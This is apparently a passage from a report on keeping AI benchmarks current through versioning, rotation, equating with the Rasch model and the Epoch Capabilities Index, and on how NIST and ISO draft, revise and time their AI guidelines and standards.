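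The task also leaves much room for improvement because a system has to rank the relevant documents ahead of hundreds of thousands of others. NIST's face recognition tests instead avoided early saturation by running a very large number of searches. By 2018 the best algorithm failed to rank the right person first in only 0.23% of searches, but NIST could still tell the leading algorithms apart. At that error rate, a test with 1,000 questions would produce only two or three mistakes.

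The TREC-8 result doesn't apply to every old collection. A collection with shallower pools, or with entries from only a few similar systems, could have missed many more relevant documents. The result also covers only systems that return a ranked list, and the old judgments can't score a chatbot that writes its own answer. Contamination is another risk, because the TREC-8 judgments have been public for more than 20 years and a developer who wanted a high score could train a search engine on them.

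## How a test is renewed without losing comparison with earlier results

Most tests need more upkeep than the TREC-8 collection, and upkeep makes old and new scores harder to compare. Leading systems will eventually master an unchanged test or learn its answers. But if an evaluator replaces the questions and the best score falls from 80% to 70%, the systems may be worse or the new questions may be harder.

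### One set that stays and one that changes

NIST dealt with this problem in its evaluations of translation software by running two tests side by side. In the plan for its 2008 evaluation, NIST (2008) divided the Arabic and Chinese texts into two sets of equal size. After participants translated the "Current" set, NIST gave them the reference translations to study. The "Progress" set was for comparing results from year to year. Participants translated it, submitted the output, and then had to delete the texts and every file they had made from them.

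NIST used the same Progress texts again in 2009 and 2012. These are the results for Arabic that NIST (2009) published for organizations that had entered both years:

| Organization | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| BBN Technologies | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| University of Southern California / Language Weaver | 0.403 | 0.430 |
| SRI International | 0.401 | 0.409 |
| Polytechnic University of Catalonia | 0.296 | 0.330 |
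| AppTek | 0.420 | 0.396 |

The texts were identical, so differences in difficulty can't explain the changes. The comparison is still imperfect because the first three organizations' 2008 entries were combined systems, which merge the output of several translation programs.

NIST had also changed its scoring program between the two years. The score, called BLEU, measures how many word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations. It includes a penalty for translations that are too short:

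penalty factor = exp(1 − r/c), if c is less than r

Here c is the length of the system's translation and r is the length of the reference. NIST had four references for each text. The old program took r from the shortest one, and the new program took it from the one closest in length to the system's translation. Suppose a system's output is 22,000 words long, the shortest references total 18,000 words and the closest ones total 23,000. The old program would apply no penalty, while the new one would multiply the score by 0.956, reducing 0.420 to 0.401. That loss is about as large as BBN's gain for the year. NIST kept the results comparable by also running the new program on the 2008 translations. It could do this only because it had kept them.

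The 2012 evaluation was the last to use the Progress set. NIST's *OpenMT12 Evaluation* (2011) promised participants the data afterwards, and NIST (2013) released it to other researchers the following April, with the references and the scoring program. Outsiders could then check the data for mistakes, which they couldn't do while it was secret. The arrangement was weak because NIST emailed the texts to participants and had to trust them to delete everything. NIST mostly limited the Progress set to organizations that had completed earlier evaluations, but a commercial developer today would have much more to gain from keeping a copy.

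### Versions, reserves and dates

Evaluators who can't keep a test set unchanged usually publish numbered versions, each with fixed items and a fixed scoring rule, and list the differences in a change log. Readers can't learn from the change log how much harder the new version is, so evaluators also have to run some old systems on it.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) has scores for seven models on two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line. Cognition is the company behind the coding agent Devin, and SWE-2 and SWE-1.7 are its own models. Here are five of the seven:

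| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

The top score fell from 93% on version 2.1 to 58% on version 4. The same models were tested on both, so the drop means that the new version must be much harder, not that coding agents got worse. The new version also shows differences between models that the old one had hidden. SWE-2 was 2.9 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on version 2.1 but 30.6 points behind on version 4.

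Rotation replaces a test's items gradually. Suppose an evaluator uses 600 items and keeps 400 in reserve. Each year it replaces the 120 items that have been in use longest with items from the reserve. Two consecutive tests then share 480 items, and the evaluator can compare systems on those alone. The reserve runs out after a little over three years, so someone has to keep writing new items to the same standard.

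The choice of which items to retire also affects scores. Suppose the evaluator instead removes 120 items that every system gets right and adds 120 that a typical system gets right half the time. A typical system that scored 85% before will now score 75%, although it hasn't changed.

Another remedy is to use only test items newer than a system's training data. NIST applied a version of this rule in one part of its 2008 translation test. It had drawn the test texts from July 2007, so participants could train on any publicly available data created before that month. For a language model, the evaluator would choose problems published after the developer stopped collecting training data.

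Using problems newer than a model's training data protects a test only temporarily. Problems from June are new to a model trained on data up to May, but not to its successor trained on data up to September. The evaluator also has to rely on the developer's stated training cutoff, and an agent with web access may find a recently posted solution. Because each model generation gets different problems, it is also harder to compare one generation with the next.

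### A stricter standard for the same job

An evaluator can also change what counts as a good answer. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding benchmark that Cognition released in June 2026. The benchmark tests whether a project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes go into the code, would accept ("merge") the model's change. The grading combines hidden tests with a list of criteria written by maintainers. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria include whether the change breaks something else and whether it follows the project's conventions. Some criteria are blocking, and a solution that fails any of them gets zero.

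Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) kept this approach but made the standard stricter. Compared with version 1.1, its tasks have 43% more blocking criteria and come from 55% more repositories, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the model should fix both.

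Cognition ran eight models on both versions, each at its best reasoning effort:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
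| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The gap between the best and worst model grew from 11 points to 28, so the new version distinguishes models better. The reason scores fell is less clear, because Cognition changed the tasks and the grading at the same time. Stricter grading could account for a good part of the drop. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of meeting each blocking criterion, independently of the others. Raising the number of criteria from seven to ten, a 43% increase, would lower its chance of avoiding a zero from about 70% to 60%. An evaluator could separate the two effects by grading saved answers to the old tasks by the new standard, as NIST did with the 2008 translations. That would take far more work here, because maintainers would have to write new criteria for every old task.

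Cognition grades its own model, SWE-2, which invites suspicion, but SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth on the new version of the test. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. That lead should have shrunk if Cognition had merely tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks. SWE-2 probably fell because Kimi K3 does badly on larger tasks and SWE-2 inherited the weakness.

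### Linking two tests

Organizations that run school and professional exams can't reuse last year's questions, but a student who gets a harder exam shouldn't be worse off. Adjusting scores so that they mean the same thing on both exams is called equating. The organization can't give both years the same average, because this year's students may really be better.

A common solution is the Rasch model, which gives the probability P that someone answers an item correctly:

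P = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty. This equation is a rearranged form of the one in NIST's statistical report. CAISI also uses it to combine benchmarks, and says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

A system with an ability of θ = 2.2 would score about 90% on items of difficulty 0 and about 55% on items of difficulty 2. If an evaluator replaced the easier items with the harder ones, the system's score would fall by about 35 points without any change in its ability.

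To use the model, the evaluator needs to know how difficult the new items are compared with the old ones. The equation depends only on the difference between θ and b, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged. The scale therefore has to be fixed separately. Exam designers usually do this with anchor items, which appear on both tests and keep the difficulties they had on the first.

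For example, suppose that system A scored 90% on an old test with items of difficulty 0, so its ability is 2.2. The new test contains some of those items as anchors. System B takes the new test and gets 95% of the anchors right but only 60% of the new items:

- B's ability, from the anchors: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94
- difficulty of the new items: 2.94 − ln(0.60/0.40) = 2.54
- A's expected score on the new items: 1/(1 + exp(−(2.2 − 2.54))) = 42%

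B's 60% is therefore a better result than A's 90%, and the evaluator can work this out without running A again.

### When an anchor leaks

The calculation would be badly wrong if B saw the anchors during training. If B now gets 99% of them right but still scores 60% on the new items, the evaluator would estimate its ability at 4.60 instead of 2.94, and the difficulty of the new items at 4.19 instead of 2.54.

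The error also spreads to systems that never saw the anchors. If system C later scores 60% on the new items, the evaluator will also estimate its ability at 4.60. A leaked set of anchors can shift the whole scale and make a year of normal progress look like a breakthrough, whereas an ordinary leaked item raises one system's score a little.

The evaluator can find a few leaked anchors because they will look much easier than before compared with the other anchors. This check won't work if all the anchors leaked, because they will still be consistent with each other. Running system A on the new items would reveal the problem, because the faulty scale predicts a score of 12% and A would get about 42%.

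An evaluator that publishes its items, and so has none it can safely reuse as anchors, can instead link two versions by testing old systems on both. But linking through a single system is risky, as the Terminal-Bench scores show. In the Rasch model, the difference in difficulty between two versions should be about the same whichever system is used to measure it. If all the items within a version are treated as equally hard, the difference is 1.9 based on GPT-6 Astra's scores and 4.0 based on SWE-1.7's. These estimates are too far apart for chance to explain. The two versions may test partly different skills, or some developers may have prepared their models more for the older kind of task.

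An evaluator should therefore link the old and new versions of a test through several different kinds of systems. Open-weight models are especially useful because the evaluator can keep a copy and run the same model years later. A company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts.

Each link also adds some error. If every yearly link has an independent error of about 0.1 on the ability scale, a chain of nine links has an error of about 0.3, or about seven percentage points for a system that gets half the items right.

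### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to dozens of benchmarks at once. It is meant to track progress for longer than any one benchmark can, since Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) develops the method using 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 scores, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

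The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds a slope, α, to the Rasch model:

expected score = 1/(1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope shows how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But when a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at distinguishing models near that level, but its scores approach the maximum sooner as models improve.

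Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale with two models instead of anchor items: Claude 3.5 Sonnet is always 130 and GPT-5 is always 150. A leaked question can't shift the scale as directly as in the example above, but any error in those two models' scores affects every other model's position. Epoch AI recalculates all the values together when it adds results, so a model's ECI may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. Anyone who quotes an ECI value should therefore give the date.

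A very new benchmark is hard to place on the scale. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the data can't show whether the benchmark is hard or extremely hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores outside that range provide little information about ability.

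CAISI's scale is smaller than Epoch AI's but better controlled. CAISI gives every model the same scaffold and token budget, whereas Epoch AI combines its own results with those that other organizations obtained under different conditions. Easy tests that barely separate the leading models can still help CAISI place older and weaker models on the same scale. In its DeepSeek V4 comparison, for example, all four models scored at least 90% on each of three mathematics tests.

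Two scales with the same name may not be comparable. Anthropic runs its own version of Epoch AI's index with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results connect those benchmarks to the public ones, so the company's internal values can't be compared directly with the published index.

### Objections to a single number

Putting models on a single scale assumes that a model that is better at one thing is generally better at others, which is roughly true. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, and 0.68 between benchmarks on different kinds of task. But Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension accounts for only about half the variation in scores. A much weaker second dimension, which was only borderline significant, separated models good at agent tasks, including Anthropic's Claude models, from those good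 at vision and advanced mathematics.

Hardy and colleagues compared six possible structures for public leaderboard results. A structure with a general ability and a separate ability for each benchmark predicted the results slightly better than one with only a general ability. A security agency that watched only a model's overall score could miss a large improvement in hacking, because the overall score might hardly change.

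*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay critical of such measures, makes a different objection, that the distance between two points on the index depends on the equation Epoch AI chose. The same is true of IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. The essay's argument is stronger, because another reasonable equation could keep the models in the same order but stretch one part of the scale. A claim that progress has sped up is therefore less secure than a claim that one model is better than another.

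The statistical methods may also fit AI poorly. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that these methods were developed for exams that many people take. AI benchmarks have far more items and far fewer test takers, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters instead of being spread evenly.

### When to retire a test

NIST has no general rule for when a benchmark should end, but the cases in this and earlier sections suggest some signs that an evaluator could check. The thresholds below are proposals, and other values could be defended:

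| Sign | Possible threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders near the ceiling | Four of the five best systems score above 90%, or chance could explain the gaps between all five | Add harder items and keep some old ones for linking |
| Confirmed leak | A model can recite an item's answer | Retire the item, or the whole test if nobody can tell how many leaked |
| Faulty items | Faults could explain over half of the best system's failures | Repair the items and grade old answers again, or retire the test |
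| Failed link | Old systems disagree widely about how much harder the new version is | Start a new record instead of extending the old one |

No single sign would be enough to show that a test needs repair. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9% when OpenAI stopped using it, so a rule about scores above 90% would not have flagged it. The rule about faults would have, because OpenAI's audit found faults in tasks making up 16.4% of the test, and the best model was failing 19.1%. By that rule, the test needed repair once the best score passed about 67%, which happened at least six months before OpenAI stopped using it. But nobody could have applied the rule without first auditing the test.

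Replacing a test on a fixed schedule, such as every two years, is simpler. The evaluator can plan the work, and nobody can delay it because their own system is in the lead. But a two-year schedule would have been much too slow for SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended for less than five months. It would also have retired the TREC-8 collection long before it stopped being useful.

A fixed schedule works better for inspecting a test than for retiring it. An evaluator could check a random sample of items every six months, try to get new models to reproduce them, and retire the test only when one of the signs appears. If 5 of 100 sampled items were faulty, the share of faulty items in the whole test would probably be between 2% and 11%, which is precise enough to decide whether a full audit is worth the money.

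Before dropping the old test, the evaluator should run it alongside the new one on the same systems, at least some of which must still score differently on the old test. If every available system already scores 99% on it, the scores are nearly useless for linking the two tests, and the evaluator will have to find older or weaker systems that score lower.

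## How guidelines and standards are drafted and revised

An evaluator can replace a test's questions without asking anyone. It takes longer to revise the documents that tell evaluators how to test, because NIST asks the public to comment first and an international standard needs the votes of many countries.

### From concept paper to final version

Most NIST guidelines follow a similar process. NIST's *DRAFT Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) describes the steps for a guide on AI and cybersecurity. Staff read the literature and talk to interested organizations, then announce the project and invite volunteers to join a "community of interest". They publish a concept paper with possible approaches and discuss it at a public workshop. They then release an initial public draft, collect comments and hold a second workshop. After that, NIST either finishes the document or issues a second public draft.

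NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025, before the initial public draft, according to National Law Review. It then held three online working sessions in April and May 2026, listed on NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* page.

NIST gives the public anywhere from two weeks to three months to comment:

| Draft | Comment period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls | July 22 to August 5, 2025 | 14 |
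| Taxonomy of attacks on AI | November 9 to December 18, 2026 | 39 |
| Preliminary draft on AI and cybersecurity | December 16, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | 45 |
| SP 800-100, a security handbook for executives | October 12 to December 4, 2026 | 53 |
| AI 800-2, on benchmark evaluations | January 30 to March 31, 2026 | 60 |
| SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift | November 24, 2026 to February 22, 2027 | 90 |

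The two-week period, which NIST called "expedited", was for a narrow change. An executive order had told NIST to add advice on installing software updates safely. By contrast, NIST first published the handbook in 2006 and did not draft a revision until 20 years later (NIST, 2026).

Comments can change a document substantially. In February 2025 NIST drafted a cybersecurity profile for chip makers. NIST (2026) released a second draft 22 months later, after removing a set of tables and making it clearer that the profile is voluntary. But NIST decides which suggestions to accept.

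A project can also spend a long time in its early stages. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 prompted NIST to study how organizations should handle AI incidents, such as attacks on a model or harm from a malfunction. NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026 and published its findings that November. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating NIST's incident response guide as future work. Fifteen months after the plan, NIST had a good account of what people wanted but had not produced a new guideline.

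### Eighteen months to version 1.0

The AI Risk Management Framework is NIST's best-known AI document, and it has been through almost every stage of drafting and revision. Its voluntary advice is for any organization that builds or uses AI and is arranged under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting and what could go wrong, "measure" covers testing and tracking risks, and "manage" covers what to do about them.

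NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) gives the main dates:

- July 29, 2021: request for information
- October 2021: first workshop
- December 13, 2021: concept paper
- March 2022: first draft and second workshop
- October 2022: third workshop, on the second draft
- January 26, 2023: version 1.0

Developing NIST's AI Risk Management Framework took 18 months and drew about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations, according to Dark Reading's *NIST Risk Management Framework Aims to Improve Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence*. NIST missed Congress's two-year deadline by 25 days, a short delay for a document with that many contributors.

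Comments on the second draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework closed on September 29, 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The framework still applied because its advice doesn't depend on any particular kind of model. But organizations that wanted NIST's advice on chatbots had to wait until July 2024, when the agency published a supplement called the Generative AI Profile.

The "measure" function shows how general the advice is. Under its 22 items, grouped in four categories, organizations should choose suitable methods and record which risks they can't measure. They should evaluate the system for validity, safety, security, privacy, fairness and other properties, track risks over time, and check whether their measurements are any good. One item is to document how far results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed the system, which is the same problem as generalized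 accuracy.

None of the 22 items names a benchmark or sets a passing score, so nothing in the function can saturate. This is probably the main reason the text has lasted nearly four years when many benchmarks last only one or two. It also means two companies can follow the framework and produce results that nobody can compare.

NIST describes its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* as a "living document" and identifies versions with two numbers, a system it had already described in the *AI RMF 2nd Draft* (2022). The first number changes only with a major revision and the second with a minor one. The Playbook, an online companion with suggested actions, can change more often.

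The framework also mentions a formal review with input from the AI community, which is "expected to take place no later than 2028". NIST did not promise a review by that date, and a review could conclude that the text needs no changes.

### Draft version 2.0

The revision began early, at least partly for political reasons. The AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page repeats that instruction and says a revised version is in progress. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revision on a slide headed "Looking Ahead".

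On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft for public comment under a new name, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. That was more than 16 months after the instruction and about 46 months after version 1.0.

Under NIST's own numbering scheme, the draft's version number marks it as a major revision, whereas deleting some references would have fit a version 1.1. The draft keeps the four functions, "govern", "map", "measure" and "manage", so a company that organized its procedures under them can keep those headings, but its work depends on the items under each one.

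The Action Plan's instruction applies most directly to "govern", because version 1.0 has a category there on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. It could also affect two items under "measure", one on evaluating fairness and bias and the other on assessing the environmental impact of training and running models.

NIST could keep both items and still follow the instruction. A difference in error rates between two groups is a measurement, and NIST has published many such differences for face recognition. An organization can also report how much electricity a model uses without mentioning the climate. But if NIST removed the fairness item, the "measure" function would have the same gap that civil rights groups criticized in AI 800-2.

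"Measure" also needs additions. Version 1.0 has no items written for agents, which were barely on the market in 2022. An organization using agents therefore has to decide for itself whether tracking risks includes checking that an agent performs the same task the same way twice. NIST should settle this question in a major revision.

### How a consensus standard gets made

The framework isn't a voluntary consensus standard as the federal government defines one, although NIST consulted widely on it and calls the process "consensus-driven". Under Circular A-119, a policy from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the organization that writes such a standard must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, give them due process and let them appeal. It must also reach consensus, which means general agreement but not necessarily unanimity, with a fair answer to every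 objection.

The circular carries out a 1995 law, the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act. Federal agencies must use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless using them would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that wants to require a certain kind of AI test is therefore supposed to look first for a standard from a body such as ISO. If it finds nothing suitable, the agency has to write its own requirement or do without.

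An ISO standard normally goes through six stages:

1. Proposal: member countries vote for 12 weeks on whether to start, and enough of them must offer experts.
2. Preparation: a working group writes a draft.
3. Committee: national bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, sometimes more than once.
4. Enquiry: all ISO members can vote on the draft over 12 weeks.
5. Approval: members hold a final eight-week vote, which they can skip if the enquiry vote succeeds without technical changes.
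6. Publication.

The rules for the two later votes make it hard to override a minority. At least two-thirds of the committee's participating countries that vote must be in favor, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against. If 30 participating countries vote and no others do, with 21 in favor and 9 against, the draft meets the first requirement with 70% support but fails the second because 30% opposed it.

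The votes and comment periods alone take about 40 weeks if the committee skips none of them. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

ISO then reviews each international standard at least every five years. It asks its members whether to confirm, revise or withdraw the text. If they confirm it, the text stays the same and a new five-year period begins, so a standard can be nearly ten years old and still officially current. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, dates from December 2023, so its first review is due by the end of 2028. ISO reviews technical specifications, which are more provisional, after three years. The committee's 2022 document on measuring classification performance was a technical specification.

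### Giving the committee a draft

In March 2025 NIST started a pilot to shorten this process, in which it offers a standards organization a zero draft, a nearly complete text, as the basis for a new project. NIST says it had heard two complaints that are hard to address together: AI standards take too long, and too few kinds of people help write them. With a zero draft, anyone can email comments without joining a committee, and the committee doesn't have to write the text from scratch.

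NIST asks for topic suggestions, picks a topic, publishes an outline and then drafts the text over several rounds of comments. It chose two topics for the pilot, one of which is public documentation for models and datasets. NIST released the draft on that topic in July 2026, with comments due by September 16, and says the next version may be the last.

The other draft, on TEVV, has moved more slowly. NIST took comments on an outline until September 12, 2025. As of July 30, 2026, nearly 17 months into the pilot, it had still published only an outline. One of the AI Consortium's task groups is now supposed to draft the text.

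The outline, NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025), is mostly an attempt to clarify terms. "Evaluation" is the general term for judging how far something meets defined criteria. Verification means checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it suits its intended use. Testing is one method of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure. For example, if the heating agency had ordered a program that sorts 90% of applications correctly, the model that scored 94% would pass verification but could fail validation because of the urgent cases it missed.

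NIST left specific test methods to an appendix, reasoning that the field is changing too fast to standardize them. This is sensible for a standard that must last five years, but a laboratory could follow the finished standard and still have to look elsewhere for advice on how many trials to run or how to detect contamination.

Once the draft is ready, NIST will submit it to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States on the international AI standards committee, SC 42. If both committees take it up, NIST will have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor, and it doesn't expect to maintain its own version.

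A zero draft can shorten the preparation stage but not the votes, and NIST's own drafting takes time. Suppose NIST submits the TEVV text in March 2027, two years after the pilot began, and SC 42 finishes in 18 months, half the usual 36. The standard would appear in September 2028, 42 months after NIST started. The project could still be worthwhile if the wider consultation produces a better standard, but so far it is hard to justify on speed.

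### Rules that point to an old edition

A new edition of a standard doesn't necessarily change anyone's obligations. A federal agency can make a standard binding by naming it in a regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. Under the Federal Register's rules, this adopts only the edition that its director approved. When the standards organization publishes a new edition, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its regulation, usually after another round of public comment. This prevents a private committee from changing federal law on its own. Under Circular A-119, agencies are supposed to review these references periodically, but they have many other duties.

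NIST's SP 800-171 explains how government contractors should protect sensitive information on their computers. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, but the Defense Department's rule for certifying contractors, which took effect that December, required Revision 2. A company that followed NIST's latest advice could therefore still have to prove that it met the previous version.

A contract that refers to whichever edition is current can impose a new edition before contractors have had time to prepare. The Defense Department's standard contract clause called for the version of SP 800-171 in effect when the department invited bids, so Revision 3 would have applied to new contracts immediately. To prevent this, the department issued a special order in May 2024 that kept contractors on Revision 2.

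State laws that name NIST's AI framework generally refer to its current edition. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required organizations using high-risk AI to run a reasonable risk management program. ISO/IEC 42001 and the "latest version" of NIST's framework were among the standards for judging what was reasonable. The Texas law that took effect in January 2026 helps a company defend itself if it finds a violation through its own review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework.

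Version 2.0's new name, "SI Risk Management Framework", doesn't appear in laws that refer to the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework". A court would probably accept the new document as the latest version, since NIST calls it the successor, but a company that prefers the old text can now argue that the old text still applies. The Texas law raises a different problem because it refers to the supplement, the Generative AI Profile. If NIST finishes version 2.0 without updating the profile, Texas companies will still be following a 2024 document written to accompany version 1.0.

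Colorado's legislature was mainly worried about discrimination by algorithms. If the final version 2.0 says less about fairness, companies following a law like Colorado's would get weaker advice on discrimination, even though no state legislator voted for the change. Legislators who write "latest version" into a law are trusting every future administration to keep the document suitable for their purpose.

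### How fast a document should move

These are some of the durations for NIST and ISO documents:

| Document | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53, small update in 2023 | Draft to release | Under 1 |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Request for information to release | 18 |
| Privacy Framework 1.1 | Draft to release | 20 |
| Typical ISO standard | Proposal to publication | 36 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0 to draft 2.0 | 46 |
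| ISO standard | Longest time between reviews | 60 |
| SP 800-100 | First edition to draft revision | About 240 |

AI developers release models much faster than standards bodies write standards. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Fable 5.2 and at least five models in between, or about one every six weeks. At that rate, one developer would release a dozen models in the time NIST took to write version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework, and about two dozen in the time ISO takes to write a standard.

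Those who want documents published faster can point out that outdated advice misleads evaluators. An evaluator who follows a guide written for chatbots may never check what an agent does with its tools. Those who want a slower process worry that short deadlines exclude groups with few staff. A large security company that pays people to read drafts can respond within two weeks, but a tenants' group that wants to object to a method for testing rental software probably can't. A quick document may therefore reflect only the views of organizations that had staff available, which gives others less reason to follow it.

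The European Union's AI Act shows what can happen when a law depends on slow standards. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems and leaves most of the technical detail to standards. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the work slipped into 2026, the year the high-risk requirements were due to apply.

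In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the most delayed standards, partly by letting a draft skip its final vote if it passed the earlier one. The next month, also under pressure from the delays, the European Commission proposed postponing the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for many of them.

A late NIST document does less damage because few American rules depend on it. A year's delay to the TEVV draft would not prevent any company from complying with the law. For the same reason, nobody outside NIST has much power to speed up the work.

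The disagreement is easier to handle if different parts of a document can change at different speeds. Definitions, responsibilities and the order of evaluation steps change slowly and benefit most from broad agreement. Lists of known attacks and recommended settings need frequent updates. NIST already does some of this by putting the year in the number of its taxonomy of attacks on AI. The 2026 draft concentrates on attacks on agents (NIST, 2026). People expect a document numbered by year to be replaced, and an outdated entry in it does less harm than an outdated requirement.

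NIST (2026) finished version 1.1 of the Privacy Framework, a sister document to the AI framework, on December 8, mainly so that organizations could use it more easily with the Cybersecurity Framework. Even this minor revision came almost three years after NIST had last updated the Cybersecurity Framework, in February 2024. But NIST also moved two appendices and the usage section of the Privacy Framework to the web, according to Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1, aligning it more closely with Cybersecurity Framework*. It should now be able to correct those parts without producing a version 1.2.

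Guidance on a web page can change without notice. An auditor who checks a company in June needs to know what the guidance was in January, so NIST would have to keep dated copies and a list of changes, as careful evaluators do for benchmarks.

### Whether standards make a difference

There is very little evidence on whether AI standards do any good, though people draft and revise them on the assumption that they do. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, found no formal or shared method for measuring whether standards increase innovation or trust. Julia Lane, a professor emerita at New York University, wrote the report under an agreement with NIST, which published it in January 2026 as GCR 26-069. The conclusions are hers and not necessarily the agency's.

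Lane says evidence is lacking mainly because the data needed to judge the effects of investments in science have been poor and because people often treat finishing a standard as the goal in itself. The existing measures mostly count use, such as how many laboratories are accredited for a test procedure or how many products are certified, so a standard can do well on them without making any AI system more accurate.

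She proposes that the evaluator first write a "theory of change", an account of how the work on a standard is supposed to lead to a result people want. The evaluator then estimates the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the standard.

Her main example is software that decides whether records in two databases refer to the same person. Suppose a standard for testing such software comes out, and a year later the companies that adopted it have reduced their average error rate from 5.0% to 3.0%. It would be tempting to credit the standard with two percentage points. But suppose companies that didn't adopt it also improved, from 4.8% to 3.6%, because everyone had access to better models. The estimated effect of the standard is then:

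(5.0 − 3.0) − (4.8 − 3.6) = 0.8 percentage points

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the standard. That assumption is doubtful for AI standards because adoption is voluntary, so the companies that choose a standard may already be more careful, with bigger testing teams and faster progress. Lane warns about this self-selection. She also notes that products often draw on several standards, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one, and that a standard that works in banking may do nothing in agriculture.

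A full evaluation would also cost money. Lane cites a federal task force on shared AI research computing, which recommended spending $5 million a year to evaluate an organization with a proposed six-year budget of $2.6 billion. That is a little over 1% of the budget. Studies that use existing data can be much cheaper than randomized trials.

Lane's report is a proposal, and nobody has yet applied the approach to an AI standard. NIST had already invited evaluations of its risk framework's effectiveness in the framework's second draft, as FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* (2022) reported. A good evaluation of version 1.0 would be much harder to do now, because the evaluator would need to know how organizations managed AI risks before January 2023, and most of them probably kept no usable records.

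NIST can still avoid that problem with the TEVV standard, which is probably at least two years away. It could ask a sample of laboratories now how they test AI systems, how often they find serious faults before release and how often customers find them afterwards. If it asked the same laboratories again a few years after publication, it could compare those that adopted the standard with those that didn't.

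## Staff, money and independence

Every part of keeping tests and guidelines current takes staff and money, including surveying laboratories before and after a standard appears. NIST has a small AI budget, and its frontier AI center lost two directors between April and July 2026.

### What revision costs

The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam came to about $200 a question. Checking questions can cost more than writing them. Software engineers did at least 828 reviews for OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. If each review took two hours, the reviews would have taken one engineer about ten months of working time.

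Staff also need time to read comments on guidelines. A request for advice on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions, according to NIST. One person spending an hour on each would need ten weeks to read them all.

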